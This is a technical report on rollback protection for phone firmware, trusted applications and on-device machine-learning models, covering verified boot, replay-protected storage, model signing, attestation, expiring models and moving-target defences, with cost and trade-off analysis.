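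Many phones keep two copies of the system so they can return to the old one if an update fails. These phones should raise the stored index only after the new system has started successfully, and one suggested design does this at the next restart. Until the index rises, the bootloader still accepts the old system.

The protection depends on the bootloader, on storage that reveals tampering, and on the phone being locked. Someone who is physically present may be able to unlock the phone, but unlocking must erase the user's data and reset the stored indexes to zero. An unlocked phone shows a warning when it starts but can run an old system. Erasing the data makes unlocking less useful to a thief who wants to read it, but it does not stop an owner from running an old version.

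### Storage that resists replay

A stored version number is useful only if an attacker cannot restore an earlier one. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, documentation for a widely used bootloader, describes keeping these version numbers, called rollback indexes, in a replay-protected memory block on the phone's storage chip. This option uses OP-TEE, an operating system for the trusted execution environment (TEE).

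*Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) explains how such storage works. The manufacturer gives the storage chip and the TEE the same secret key. Every message between them carries a code calculated with that key, so Android cannot forge an instruction to change the stored number. The chip also counts writes, so it can reject a genuine instruction that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

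The same storage can protect trusted applications, small programs that run inside the TEE and handle tasks such as fingerprint checks and mobile payments. A phone keeps these programs as files in Android's ordinary file system, where someone with control of Android can replace them. In OP-TEE, a loader first checks the program's signature and then compares its version with the stored one:

- if the program's version is lower, the loader refuses it
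- if the versions are equal, the loader runs it
- if the program's version is higher, the loader stores the new number and runs it

This stops rollback only if the key remains secret, the loader works correctly and the vendor raises the version number after fixing a flaw.

### Small devices and cars

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has a project called SUIT for updating small connected devices. In SUIT, a signed document called a manifest describes each update. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) requires every manifest to have a sequence number that only goes up. A device must reject a manifest with a lower number than any it already holds. Manifests can also identify other manifests they depend on, for instance by hash, which makes mix-and-match attacks harder.

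An expiry date is optional because not every device has a trustworthy clock. The design relies on the signing keys and does not cover attackers with physical access to the device. The file format for these manifests was still a draft in June 2026 (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026, *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest*).

Uptane adapts The Update Framework to vehicles, which contain many small computers called control units. An image repository holds metadata for all available software, and a director repository specifies what each vehicle should install. A primary control unit downloads the updates and passes them to secondary ones.

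A control unit that performs Uptane's full verification checks that the director and image repositories agree. An attacker who controls only the director therefore cannot make the unit install software that the image repository does not list. Secondary units with little computing power may check only the director's metadata, so their safety depends more on the director's keys.

### Offline devices and wrong clocks

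Comparing version numbers requires neither a network connection nor a clock, so Android Verified Boot and replay-protected storage work as well offline as online. However, neither can detect a freeze, because a phone that never receives a newer version has only its old version number to compare with.

An expiry date can reveal a freeze only if the device's clock is right. If the clock is slow, an expired file still looks valid, so a freeze can last longer. If the clock is fast, genuine files look expired and updates fail. The Update Framework's specification lists wrong clocks as an open question, and Uptane expects control units to obtain the time from a trustworthy source.

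Expiry dates in The Update Framework do not disable software that is already installed. A camera that has been offline for a year keeps running its old version. When it reconnects, its saved version numbers still protect it from being rolled back further, even if the saved files have expired. VMware describes a test the framework's developers use to check this protection.

A device that has been offline for a long time is still open to an attack that version numbers cannot stop. Suppose a camera has version 3, the newest is version 9, and version 6 has a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If the attacker offers the camera version 6, the camera treats it as a genuine update because its number is higher than the stored one. Moran and colleagues describe this attack on SUIT devices, and it should work against any design that only compares version numbers.

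The remedy depends on who the attacker is. Against an attacker on the network, the device can show its user the update's expiry date and ask for confirmation. If the user is the attacker, the device has to check with something outside the user's control, such as a trusted time server, which it cannot do offline.

Expiry dates also cause trouble when a manufacturer ends support. Moran and colleagues recommend that the last version have no expiry date, because nothing will replace it. If that version later proves to have a flaw, neither its version number nor an expiry date will cause the device to reject it.

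### Rollback counters on real phones

Busch and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL studied whether phone manufacturers use the rollback counters available for trusted applications. They collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together sold more than 65% of Android phones. They extracted 35,541 trusted applications from these images. Many were copies or versions of the same program, and only 293 were unique.

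The researchers then matched 37 publicly known vulnerabilities to the applications. They found 2,582 cases of rollback exposure, in which an application had a known flaw that an attacker might later exploit by loading the old version. One flaw can account for many cases because it may appear in several phone models and in a series of firmware images for each. On the latest firmware, 265 cases remained open, affecting 29 of the 51 phone models. The table totals the results by manufacturer.

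| Manufacturer | Cases of exposure | Counter increases | Still open on latest firmware | Phone models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1,735 | 190 | 202 | 16 of 22 |
| Xiaomi | 584 | 0 | 63 | 4 of 9 |
| Oppo | 97 | 0 | 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Vivo | 166 | 0 | 22 | 4 of 7 |
| Transsion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

The numbers still open add up to 307, but the paper gives a total of 265 without explaining the difference. The number of affected phones is consistent throughout.

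Only Samsung ever raised a counter, yet it has the most open cases. Samsung supplied more than half of the firmware images, and the study could count only publicly disclosed flaws, so this does not mean that its phones were the least safe. Transsion's zeros likewise show a lack of known flaws, not effective protection.

A raised counter stopped a vulnerable version from loading in only 22 cases. In those cases, Samsung raised the counter an average of 99 days after it published the vulnerability. It did so before publication on some older phones, but an average of 245 days after publication on later phones with its own TEE software and processors. Samsung then changed its practice and raised counters regularly on the Galaxy S21 and S22.

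Removing an application from new firmware did not solve the problem either. Xiaomi stopped including one vulnerable application on the Note 11S in mid-2022, but the phone's latest firmware would still load the 2021 version because its signature remained valid and no counter had been raised to block it.

The researchers tested whether the old applications would run by taking control of Android on four phones with the newest available firmware and copying old files onto them. On a Galaxy S9, a Galaxy S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A, all 21 vulnerable applications they expected to load did load, and the researchers crashed 15 of them. The S10 rejected another vulnerable application whose counter Samsung had raised, so the mechanism worked when Samsung used it. The fourth phone, a Redmi Note 11, had no publicly known flaws to test, but it also loaded every old application they tried.

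On the S10 and the Redmi 9A, the researchers went further and took control of which instructions a vulnerable application executed. The application they attacked on the Redmi came from another device's firmware, and the Redmi accepted it.

These attacks require access to the part of Android that communicates with the TEE, which the researchers got by taking full control of each phone. A criminal would normally have to break into Android first, but the phone's owner might already have that control. The TEE's protection still failed, because it is supposed to keep its secrets even when an attacker controls Android.

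### What a raised counter reveals

Raising the counter on one phone model can endanger another that runs the same software. Suppose a manufacturer uses the same application on two models and fixes a serious flaw on both, but raises the counter on only one. Anyone who compares the firmware can see the increase and infer that older versions probably have a serious flaw. They can then look for the flaw and exploit it on the other model, which still accepts the old version.

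Busch and colleagues found, for example, that Samsung raised the counter for an application that handles protected video on the Galaxy A10 after fixing a critical flaw, but never did so on the Galaxy S10, A40 or S20, although their versions of the application shared the same code. Samsung raised the A10's counter in May 2020 and published its advisory in June, so attackers could have found a clue to the flaw in the firmware about a month earlier.

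The case shows that the information was available, but there is no evidence that an attacker used it. The link between counter increases and serious flaws also rests on only four advisories. The researchers expect the same leak between manufacturers, because many use applications from the same suppliers, but they found no clear example. They found 14 applications from the chip maker MediaTek that Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi all used. Some ran on BeanPod, a TEE with no rollback counter for its applications, so an increase elsewhere could reveal a flaw on phones that have no counter to raise.

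To avoid the leak, a manufacturer has to deliver the fix and raise the counter on every affected product before it publishes the flaw. Raising the counter regularly also helps, because an increase then no longer indicates which application had a serious problem. Samsung raises the counter on its newer phones with every other firmware update.

Samsung told the researchers that rollback protection applies to models released after the Galaxy S22. It said the change had required a huge update, including to its internal infrastructure, and could not be applied to the phones the researchers had reported. This does not quite match the study, which also found regular increases in version counters on the S21 and S22. Even on Samsung's newest phones, the researchers found a few applications without a version counter. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek had not replied by publication.

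### Having a counter and using it

Some Xiaomi phones in the EPFL study used BeanPod, whose file format has no place for a rollback counter, so Xiaomi could not have protected them without changing the format. Oppo and Vivo sold phones with Kinibi, a TEE that supports counters, but never raised one, even after flaws in several applications became public. On Samsung phones, Kinibi's counters blocked some old application versions.

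Android Verified Boot can fail in the same way. The rollback index defaults to 0, and if the manufacturer never changes it, the bootloader compares zero with zero each time the phone starts and accepts every old image with a valid signature.

The software that checks for rollback can also have bugs. Vulners' *GHSA 66X3 6CW3 V5GJ* describes a Go implementation of The Update Framework that performed its rollback checks incorrectly, so an attacker could make it install older software. Version 0.3.0 fixed the problem. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2025-2888*, a failed rollback attack on another implementation, tough, could stop a device from installing the next genuine update until someone cleared the saved files.

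Manufacturers also have reason not to raise a counter, because an increase prevents legitimate returns to old software. To let people install any earlier firmware, Google did not use counters for trusted applications on older Pixel phones. Counter increases are also harder to coordinate when the applications come from the phone manufacturer, the chip maker and outside suppliers, since each may fix its own code without knowing which phones still accept the old version.

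Google avoided much of this work on the Pixel 6 and later by no longer letting the TEE load separate applications. The applications are now part of the signed firmware image, so an attacker cannot replace one individually, but this also makes it harder for other companies to add their own.

Buyers and employers cannot easily tell which phones have effective rollback protection. Android shows the date of the latest security fixes, but a phone with current fixes can still load the vulnerable versions they replaced. Busch and colleagues propose that manufacturers state in each security advisory whether they have also raised the counter. Outsiders could then tell whether attackers can still bring back a fixed flaw.

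## Whether rollback protection carries over to models

A model is a file, so vendors can sign it and refuse old versions as they already do with software. But using rollback protection to keep old models off updated devices relies on five assumptions that are weaker for models than for ordinary software: that something trustworthy checks the model's version, that vendors raise the minimum version when an old one becomes unsafe, that a device can safely refuse an old model, that nobody needs to go back to one, and that a blocked model does no further harm.

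### What a signature on a model proves

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A signature file lists every file in the model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The recipient recalculates the hashes, and a mismatch shows that a file has changed since the publisher signed it.

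An old model passes this check just as a new one does. Maruseac and colleagues describe no test for whether a newer version exists, and they mention the model's version only among details to be added later. In OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Maruseac says the aim is a chain of custody from a model's training to its use. The next major version of the format is meant to combine many signed statements about a model in one file.

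Signing alone does not stop a distributor from continuing to serve last year's signed model unaltered. Cappos and colleagues showed that the operators of Linux mirrors could use old signed files in this way. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, argues that signing completely eliminates the risk of a dishonest distributor altering a model, but that risk does not include serving an old model unchanged.

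CoSAI's signing format lets a producer sign any statement about a model, which could include its version number. Rollback protection would also require an expiry date in the statement and a protected record on the device of the lowest version it may accept. The Update Framework already provides version comparison and expiry dates for any kind of file, so a vendor could deliver signed models through it.

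CoSAI recommends checking a model immediately before loading it, but Maruseac says some users check once after the download and then rely on storage that nobody can change. Phone storage doesn't offer that protection when the owner can replace files.

### Where the version check runs

A model packaged inside an Android app gets some rollback protection automatically. Each release of an app has an internal number, the version code. According to Google's *Version your app*, Android blocks the installation of a package with a lower version code than the one already on the phone, which also blocks the older model inside it.

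Users can get around this by uninstalling the app. Google's *How app updates work* says they can then install an older version, but lose all the app's data. Uninstalling also removes the version number Android would have compared, whereas a protected counter would survive. Losing the data is a problem for a thief who wants to read it, but an owner who prefers an old model may only have to log in again.

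Android's rule does not cover models that an app downloads from the developer's server. The app has to compare the versions itself, using a version number kept in its own storage. This check protects against an attacker on the network, who cannot reach the storage, but not against an owner with full control of the phone.

Such an owner can also change the app. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that extracts a model from an Android app, alters its weights and rebuilds the app. It worked on 327 of 403 real apps. The researchers built it so that app stores could add watermarks, but someone with similar skills could insert an old model or delete the version check.

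Putting the model in a system service protects it from ordinary apps but not from an owner with full control of the phone. Guyomard and colleagues obtained SafetyCore's weights from such a service. Android Verified Boot protects a model in the system image but does not check files that a service downloads later. Google allows users to remove AICore's updates, but this need not bring back old weights, because the phone then downloads its models again.

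A TEE can check a model's version even when the owner controls Android. It still needs protected storage for the version number, because the model file may sit in ordinary storage. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) proposes similar protection for a database, which periodically writes a hash of its contents to a trusted counter. According to the *THEMIS* paper, few mobile apps run their models in a TEE, partly because supporting models from outside developers is complicated.

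Even a perfect check inside the TEE guarantees only which model runs. If the picture reaches the model through Android and the answer returns the same way, an owner who controls Android can substitute another picture or make the app ignore the answer. A TEE that checks fingerprints can also hold a secret key and release it only after a match, so an owner who makes the app ignore a failed match still doesn't get the key. A nudity filter has no such key, because the app decides whether to show the picture.

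Rollback protection is more useful against people who lack that control. An ordinary owner may be able to reinstall an old app but not rebuild a new one. Someone who only sends pictures or runs a website cannot replace a phone's files without first breaking into the phone or interfering with its updates.

### When the minimum version has to rise

A software vendor raises a rollback counter after fixing a serious flaw and can leave it unchanged for other releases. When models are rotated, every old version counts as weak because attackers have had time to study it. The vendor therefore has to raise the counter after every release, before an attack on the previous version is ready.

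Raising the rollback counter with every release would mean 84 increases over seven years of support if releases are monthly, and about 365 if they are weekly. But of the five phone manufacturers Busch and colleagues studied, only Samsung had raised the counters of its trusted applications at all. Routine increases would at least not reveal which old versions had serious flaws.

Some hardware cannot record so many increases. Android Authority describes phones that store their security version in e-fuses, microscopic fuses inside the processor. An update permanently blows a fuse with a voltage spike. If a phone had 32 fuses for this purpose and used one per release, monthly releases would exhaust them in 32 months and weekly releases in about seven months. Replay-protected memory is more suitable because it stores a number that the phone can raise many times.

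A phone with several models could protect all their minimum versions with one counter. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a comparable design, PALÆMON, which runs in a TEE and keeps its data in an encrypted database:

1. At startup, PALÆMON compares the database's version number with a hardware counter and exits if they differ.
2. If they match, it raises the counter before accepting any request.
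3. At an orderly shutdown, it raises the database's number to match the counter again.

PALÆMON can change the database many times between startup and shutdown without updating the counter. But a crash leaves the two numbers different, which PALÆMON treats as an attack, so it will not restart. A phone that used the same rule could lose every protected model when its battery ran out, so it would need a safe way to recover.

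Fragmentation makes a single minimum version impractical. If Google required nano-v4 on every phone, phones that can run only nano-v2 would refuse to load the one model they have. Each hardware group therefore needs its own sequence of version numbers. If a group gets no newer model, raising its minimum would disable the feature.

A rollback counter does not protect a device that has not received the new version. In the worked example, weekly releases left an average of 36% of the fleet exposed because some devices were late or frozen, and rollback protection would not lower that figure. It would stop attackers from moving devices in the other 64% back to a version they can attack.

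### What a device does without a model

A phone that rejects an old operating system does not start, but one that rejects an old model mostly keeps working, so the vendor has to decide what the affected feature should do. The app can carry on without the check or switch off the feature that depends on it.

A teenager might install an old version of a nudity filter because altered pictures can get past it. If the phone refuses to run that version and shows every picture unfiltered, the pictures no longer need to be altered. Hiding every picture would prevent this but make the messaging app much less useful.

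An old filter is usually better than none. Suppose attackers have built 5% of harmful pictures to fool the old model, and it catches 90% of the others. It then misses 14.5% of harmful pictures, which is the 5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%. With no filter, the phone misses all of them. Refusing the old filter makes sense only if the phone can hold pictures back until a new filter arrives, or if the harm from the old filter's false alarms outweighs the benefit of its detections.

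Refusing an old model is safer when the model is used to grant access. If a bank's app refuses an old face-recognition model, the bank can ask the customer for another proof of identity. This is inconvenient, but an attacker gains nothing as long as the alternative is at least as hard to fool.

Google lets Android developers choose which devices receive an AI pack, so they already have to consider phones without a model. An app can hide an optional feature such as summarisation on those phones. A security camera that loses its only detection model cannot work around the loss as easily, and if it is offline it cannot download a replacement.

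### Withdrawing a faulty model

Vendors sometimes need to restore an old model because the new one crashes or gives worse answers. During a staged rollout, a developer can stop Google Play from offering the release to more users after finding a fault, but users who already have the faulty model still need a replacement.

Developers can also halt a release that Google Play already offers to everyone. According to Google's *Halting a fully rolled-out release*, Play then offers the previous version to new users and to existing users who have not installed the halted one. If the previous release contained an older model, halting the new one puts that model on more phones. Google warns that a halt may have little effect once most users have updated.

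To move users off the faulty version, developers publish the old content under a higher version number. C# Corner's *Android App Rollout/Unpublish On Google Play Console* describes this as the only way to undo a published release, and says the process is the same on iOS. Android accepts the package because its number is higher, even though the model inside is old. The version code therefore shows the order of releases, not how secure their models are. A vendor that wants to track both needs a separate security version, like the rollback index in Android Verified Boot.

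Google itself may have a quicker way to roll back apps. Jetstream Blog's *Google Play Store Strengthens Internal Rollback Functionality (v48.1)* reports finding code in the Play Store app that returns faulty apps to their previous versions in an emergency. This is one blog's reading of the code, not a documented feature for developers.

Some developers keep the old model on the phone so they can switch back at once. *Android On-device AI Model Delivery and Version Management* reports that changing a model through an app release took at least a week, which was one reason for delivering models separately. But keeping the old model on the phone also lets anyone who can make the app switch back use it.

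### CrowdStrike's faulty update

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a security software update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the faulty file contained configuration data, not code, and had passed an automated check because of a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. More than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

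The file was not a machine-learning model, but a model is also data that a program reads, so a badly formed one could crash the program too. A signature would not prevent this, because the vendor would have signed the faulty model.

CrowdStrike restored the earlier content as a newer file, so a rule against installing older files would not have blocked the repair. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), the good file had a timestamp of 05:27 or later, and computers with several copies of the file would use the good one. But some computers kept crashing before they could receive it. They could have repaired themselves only if they already had a working copy and were still allowed to use it.

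CrowdStrike shipped the machine-learning models in its product with full software releases, not through the fast channel that failed. It tested these releases internally and then with early adopters before offering them to everyone. Customers could keep some computers one or two releases behind.

After the failure, CrowdStrike promised to stage its fast updates as well, test rollback, and give customers more control over when updates arrived. By 6 August it had added more deployment stages and acceptance checks, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). These measures limit the damage from a faulty update but delay good ones. A minimum version that rose with every release would also stop customers from deliberately staying one or two releases behind.

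### Phones that cannot go back

According to 9to5Google, Google warned that Pixel 10 phones with the May 2026 update could no longer run older builds of Android 16, because the update permanently raised the minimum bootloader version. Google had given a similar warning for Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 phones in May 2025. Pixel phones receive updates far more often than Google issues such warnings, so most updates leave the minimum unchanged.

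The increase can disable the phone's fallback. Pixels keep two copies of the system, and Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* explains that after the May 2026 update, the inactive copy still has the old bootloader. If the owner then installs a build that fails to start, the phone switches to the inactive copy but cannot use its bootloader, so it no longer starts. Google tells people who install builds by hand to load the full update a second time so that both copies are usable.

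Some phones are hard to restore after a failed installation. Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026) reports complaints that Pixels in certain recovery modes need tools available only inside Google. This mainly affects people who install system software themselves.

In January 2026, Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* relayed reports that updates for several OnePlus phones blew an e-fuse. Installing older firmware could then permanently disable the phone, and only a new motherboard would reverse the change. OnePlus replied that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades and would restore them in its next routine update, according to Sattelberg's *OnePlus says its anti-rollback measures are only temporary, downgrades returning soon*.

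The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since a blown fuse cannot be restored. OnePlus could have reissued its older software with a higher security version, but it did not say so in its statement. A model vendor could do the same with old weights, provided the device treats the security version as part of the signed package rather than a permanent property of the weights. The device would then accept a model that attackers already know.

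### How long the old version can stay available

A vendor can keep the ability to undo each release by waiting some days before raising the minimum version that devices accept. Until the vendor raises it, someone who can carry out a rollback attack can return an updated device to the previous version. This matters only if an attack on that version is ready.

As in the worked example, let *T* be the number of days between releases and *x* the number an attacker needs to build an attack. Suppose devices accept the previous version for another *g* days after each release, where *g* is no longer than *T*. The previous version is *T* days old when its successor arrives and *T* + *g* days old when the minimum rises. The period in which a rollback gives the attacker a vulnerable model is therefore

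window = *T* + *g* − max(*T*, *x*), or zero if this is negative

If the vendor releases weekly and an attack takes 14 days to develop, the vendor could accept the previous version for a full week without opening a window. AICore's three-day limit on keeping an old model is well within that week. With monthly releases, the attack is ready before the successor arrives, so accepting the old version for three days opens a three-day window in every 30 days. If attackers needed only three days, the same allowance with weekly releases would open a three-day window in every seven days.

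The window grows much longer if the vendor rarely raises the minimum. If it released a model every month but raised the minimum once a year, its devices would accept 11 older versions just before each increase.

Withdrawing a faulty model also uses up the time gained by rotation. Suppose a vendor that releases weekly withdraws a new model after two days and returns the fleet to the previous one. That model is already nine days old, so an attacker who needs 14 days from a model's release to develop an attack will have one ready in five days. The vendor has to ship a good replacement by then, or the whole fleet will be exposed.

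### What attackers keep

Blocking a vulnerable version of a program on a device prevents attackers from exploiting its flaw there, but blocking an old model doesn't stop attackers from running their copy of the weights on their own computers.

Attackers who have a copy of the old model can use it to build attacks that transfer to its successor, so the value of rollback protection depends on how different the vendor makes each version. If attacks always work on the old model, blocking a rollback would lower the attacker's success rate from 100% to 19% at the transfer rate Ding and colleagues measured for their object classifier. With Shan and colleagues' versions and no filter, it would fall only to 86.6%.

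Old weights also retain any commercial value they had. A competitor who copied a model can keep using it even after all official devices no longer run it.

### Research on rolling back models

No published study appears to be devoted to rollback attacks on on-device models. The nearest work concerns models in other settings. *MammothDP* (2026) describes a system that trains decision trees on private data inside a TEE. The TEE saves the trained model, its privacy budget (a limit on how much the system may reveal about the data), and a chain of hashes covering every past input. It records the latest value of the chain separately from the saved file.

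If someone restores an old file, its hash chain no longer matches the separate record. This protects the model from rollback and prevents anyone from restoring a privacy budget that the system has already used. The design follows one continuing training process and does not have to deal with a fleet in which some devices update late and others cannot run the newest model.

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security for brain-computer interfaces, notes that an attacker with access to model distribution systems could substitute a malicious version. For a rollback attack, the attacker needs only a genuine older version. Tsiatsikas and colleagues compare ten earlier surveys of AI on phones and other edge devices. One of them, on microcontrollers, lists model updates among the software weaknesses it covers.

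The case for protecting models from rollback therefore rests mostly on evidence from ordinary software. That evidence is strong on signatures and version comparison, but is little help with fallback behaviour or attacks that transfer to the new version.

| Threat | What carries over from software | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a model during delivery | Signatures and hashes detect the change | A signature does not show whether the vendor's own model is faulty |
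| A server offers an old signed model | The device can compare versions | Model signing alone does not supply a protected minimum version |
| An attacker hides new models from a device | Expiry dates can reveal the delay | An expired filter may still be safer than no filter |
| An owner restores an old model | Verified Boot or a TEE with a counter can refuse it | An owner who controls Android may change the input or ignore the answer |
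| Attackers learn to fool each version in turn | The vendor can raise a counter | The counter has to rise with every release, which may exhaust fuses |
| A device refuses its only model | The device can stop the old file from loading | Switching off a filter may help the attacker |
| A new model is faulty | The vendor can reissue old content under a higher number | The reissued model may already be vulnerable |
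| An attacker has copied the old weights | Rollback protection can keep the old version off updated devices | It cannot recover the copy or prevent transfer to the new version |

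## Measures that narrow the gap and what they cost

Rollback protection doesn't help if a phone never received the new model. Other measures either get new models to such phones sooner or give less weight to the old model's answers. Several of these measures disadvantage the phones' owners.

### Minimum-version gates

With a minimum-version gate, a server rejects requests from any app below a stated version. The gate works only for features that need the server, such as bank payments, but it affects every phone that connects to the service, including those whose owners have turned updates off.

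Defender for Endpoint, a security product for organisations, requires a minimum version of its phone apps. Microsoft announced that versions released before February 2026 would lose access to its cloud services in phases from 10 May. On Android, the phase-out was due to start 90 days after the oldest accepted version began to roll out. The old versions would also stop receiving protection updates, so customers who missed the deadline would be less safe until they upgraded.

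To block old versions of an app, the server has to know which version sent each request, and an altered app can report a false one. Guardsquare's *You Shipped the Fix, but Your Old App Is Still Out There* (2026) ranks the ways of blocking old versions. An update prompt inside the app is the weakest, because someone who alters the app can remove it. Sending the version number with each request is only slightly better, because an attacker can repackage the old app with a newer number. Version numbers are also predictable, so the app can try one after another until the server accepts it.

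Developers can lock out old apps by changing the server's interface in a way those apps cannot handle. However, Guardsquare estimates that a reverse engineer needs between several minutes and many days to catch up, and the developer has to come up with another change for the next release.

A stronger design gives each release a random secret. The server sends a fresh value, and the app returns it signed with the secret. Nobody can reuse an intercepted answer, but anyone who extracts the secret from the new app can put it in an old one. Someone able to extract a model's weights may find this easy. Guardsquare sells tools for hiding such secrets, so it has a commercial interest in how these designs are ranked, but the weaknesses it describes are real.

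Faked version numbers matter mostly when the phone's owner is the attacker. If the owner is the intended victim, the app is usually unaltered and reports its true version. A bank can then use even a simple version number to find most of the phones that need a new model.

### What attestation proves

Attestation replaces the app's own statement with signed evidence from the device's hardware or platform. On Android, an app can request a verdict from Google's Play Integrity service and pass it to the developer's server. According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, the verdict gives the app's version code and signing certificate, and shows whether Google Play recognises the app. It also shows whether the phone is a certified device and, on Android 13 and later, provides hardware-backed proof that its bootloader is locked.

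Apple's App Attest creates a key in the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the device's hardware, and Apple certifies the key. The app signs its requests with this key. Each signed request includes a counter that must be higher than the last, so the server can reject a request that someone has recorded and sent again. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) explains that the signed data includes the app's version only on iOS 27 and later, which many iPhones do not yet run.

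Neither Apple's service nor Google's reports which model file an app has downloaded. The checks in Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* cover the app's identity and version, and Google's verdict describes the app and the phone. If the model is inside the app package, the app's version also identifies the model. A vendor that delivers the model separately to save time can no longer identify it from the app's version.

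The app could calculate the model's hash and include it in the data that the attestation covers. The server could then confirm that a genuine app, on a phone with no detected tampering, had reported that hash, but not whether the app had used that model on the real input.

Attackers can also use evidence from a phone that passes the checks to vouch for apps on other devices. Apple warns that a compromised device may pass attestation and then supply valid attestations to altered apps elsewhere. It gives developers an approximate count of the keys attested on a device over 30 days to help them notice this. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* advises against storing verdicts for later use because this makes such misuse easier.

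Play Integrity may help against users who uninstall an app to go back to an old version. Its device recall feature, still in beta, lets a developer store three bits about a phone that survive reinstallation, along with the month the developer last set each one. A vendor could set a bit whenever the phone used a current model. If an old app later contacted the server from the same phone, the vendor could tell from the date that the phone had once run a newer model.

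### Models that expire

A vendor can make a model stop working after a set date unless the phone renews it. The program that loads the model checks a signed expiry date and does not load an expired file. This can retire a model even on a phone that never contacts the vendor again, which no server-side gate can do for an offline feature. This works only if the phone already has the software that enforces the date.

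The choice of period determines how many people lose the feature. Take the fleet from the worked example, with weekly releases and an attacker who needs 14 days, and suppose each version expires a fixed time after its release. If the frozen phones' versions have all expired, the averages are:

| Expiry after release | Phones with no working model | Phones with an exposed model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 36% | 0% |
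| 30 days | 23% | 13% |
| 90 days | 15% | 21% |
| Never | 0% | 36% |

Every row adds up to 36% because expiry by itself only turns phones with an exposed model into phones with no model, without updating any of them. As with refusing an old model, whether this is worth doing depends on whether the feature has a safe fallback.

The vendor can renew the old model on phones that are online but cannot run the new one. This keeps the feature working on those phones, but also leaves them with the old model's known weakness. The renewal period also needs to be long enough to outlast outages of the vendor's renewal service, since a longer outage would disable the model across the whole fleet.

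Owners can try to defeat expiry by turning back the phone's clock. A server can compare dates with its own clock. BMI, Germany's interior ministry, proposes accepting a Play Integrity token only if its timestamp is within −1 to +5 minutes of the server's time. An offline phone has no server clock to check against. It could save the latest time it has seen in protected storage and reject anything earlier, but the owner could keep resetting the clock to that saved time.

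If models expired, people who travel without a connection or live where coverage is poor would lose the feature without choosing to. Cameras on closed networks could not renew their models without a visit from a technician. There appears to be no published test of expiring models on a real fleet, so it is unclear how often these failures would occur.

### A second check on a server

For important decisions, the vendor can run another model on its server and use its answer instead of the on-device model's. This protects any connected phone, even one that can never run a newer model.

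If the server checks only inputs that the on-device model flags, as in Chrome's phishing filter, an input that the old model misses also avoids the server. A bank could instead check all large payments and all payments to new recipients, whether or not the phone's model flags them, plus a random sample of the rest. If it sampled 5% of the rest, a fraudster making 20 such payments would have a 64% chance of facing at least one check.

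The vendor pays for the server's computing, and the user waits for its answer. If the connection fails, the app must either delay the decision or accept the on-device answer. Loss of privacy is the larger drawback. A bank already sees every payment, so checking one again reveals little, whereas a nudity filter would have to upload private photographs. Sending only a summary of the picture would reveal less, but the server would have to rely on the phone to calculate it correctly.

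### Faster delivery and switching features off

If a model is delivered separately from app and system updates, phones can get a new version without a new app release or an update from the phone manufacturer. AI packs do not allow this, because Google Play updates them with the app. Separate delivery mainly helps phones that support the new model but would otherwise get it late.

The developer has to build and run the updater, and users may pay for the downloads. A 20 MB classifier replaced weekly would use about 1 GB of data a year. A 4 GB generative model on the same schedule would use 208 GB, which is impractical for many people without home broadband.

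The vendor can switch the feature off on phones that cannot take the new model. BMI's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept* describes such a measure for a digital wallet. If a phone has a known vulnerability that could compromise the user's authentication, the system stops the phone from using certain keys. This avoids relying on a vulnerable phone, but the owner loses the functions that need those keys.

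A purely on-device feature is harder to switch off because the phone has to receive an instruction to disable it, and a phone that never checks for new models may never receive one. To switch the feature off on such phones, the vendor has to build in an expiry date beforehand.

### Phones that make their own models

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposed that each device generate its own models, so that attackers could not rely on one copy shared by the whole fleet. The device takes the factory model, changes every weight by a random amount, and retrains the result on stored examples. It repeats this to produce 20 models, which vote on each image. Disagreement signals a possible attack, because models that misclassify an altered image tend to do so in different ways.

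Attacks built on factory models succeeded against newly trained ones 6.7% of the time for handwritten digits, 7.2% for road signs and 17.3% for everyday objects. With 20 retrained models voting, the system gave the right answer for up to 98% of attacks on the road-sign and object classifiers, but did less well on digits. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same or improved slightly.

Producing 20 small road-sign classifiers, for images only 32 pixels wide, took about 45 minutes on an NVIDIA Jetson board running at up to 30 watts. That is up to 22.5 watt-hours, more than the roughly 19 watt-hours in a 5,000 mAh phone battery. Training models from scratch stopped more attacks but took up to four times as many passes through the data.

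Using the models also takes more computing time. Song and colleagues reduced this by running them one after another and stopping once enough agreed. For road signs, this used an average of 3.1 models per image at the loosest setting and 8.4 at the strictest. The system also raised false alarms on harder images, flagging more than 20% of harmless pictures of objects when it used all 20 models and the strictest setting.

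The tests favour the defence in one respect, since the attacks were built from the factory model alone and altered each image as little as possible. Larger alterations transferred more often. An attacker who knows the method could also generate a set of models and build attacks that fool all of them. This approach worked well in the newer tests by Ding and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues.

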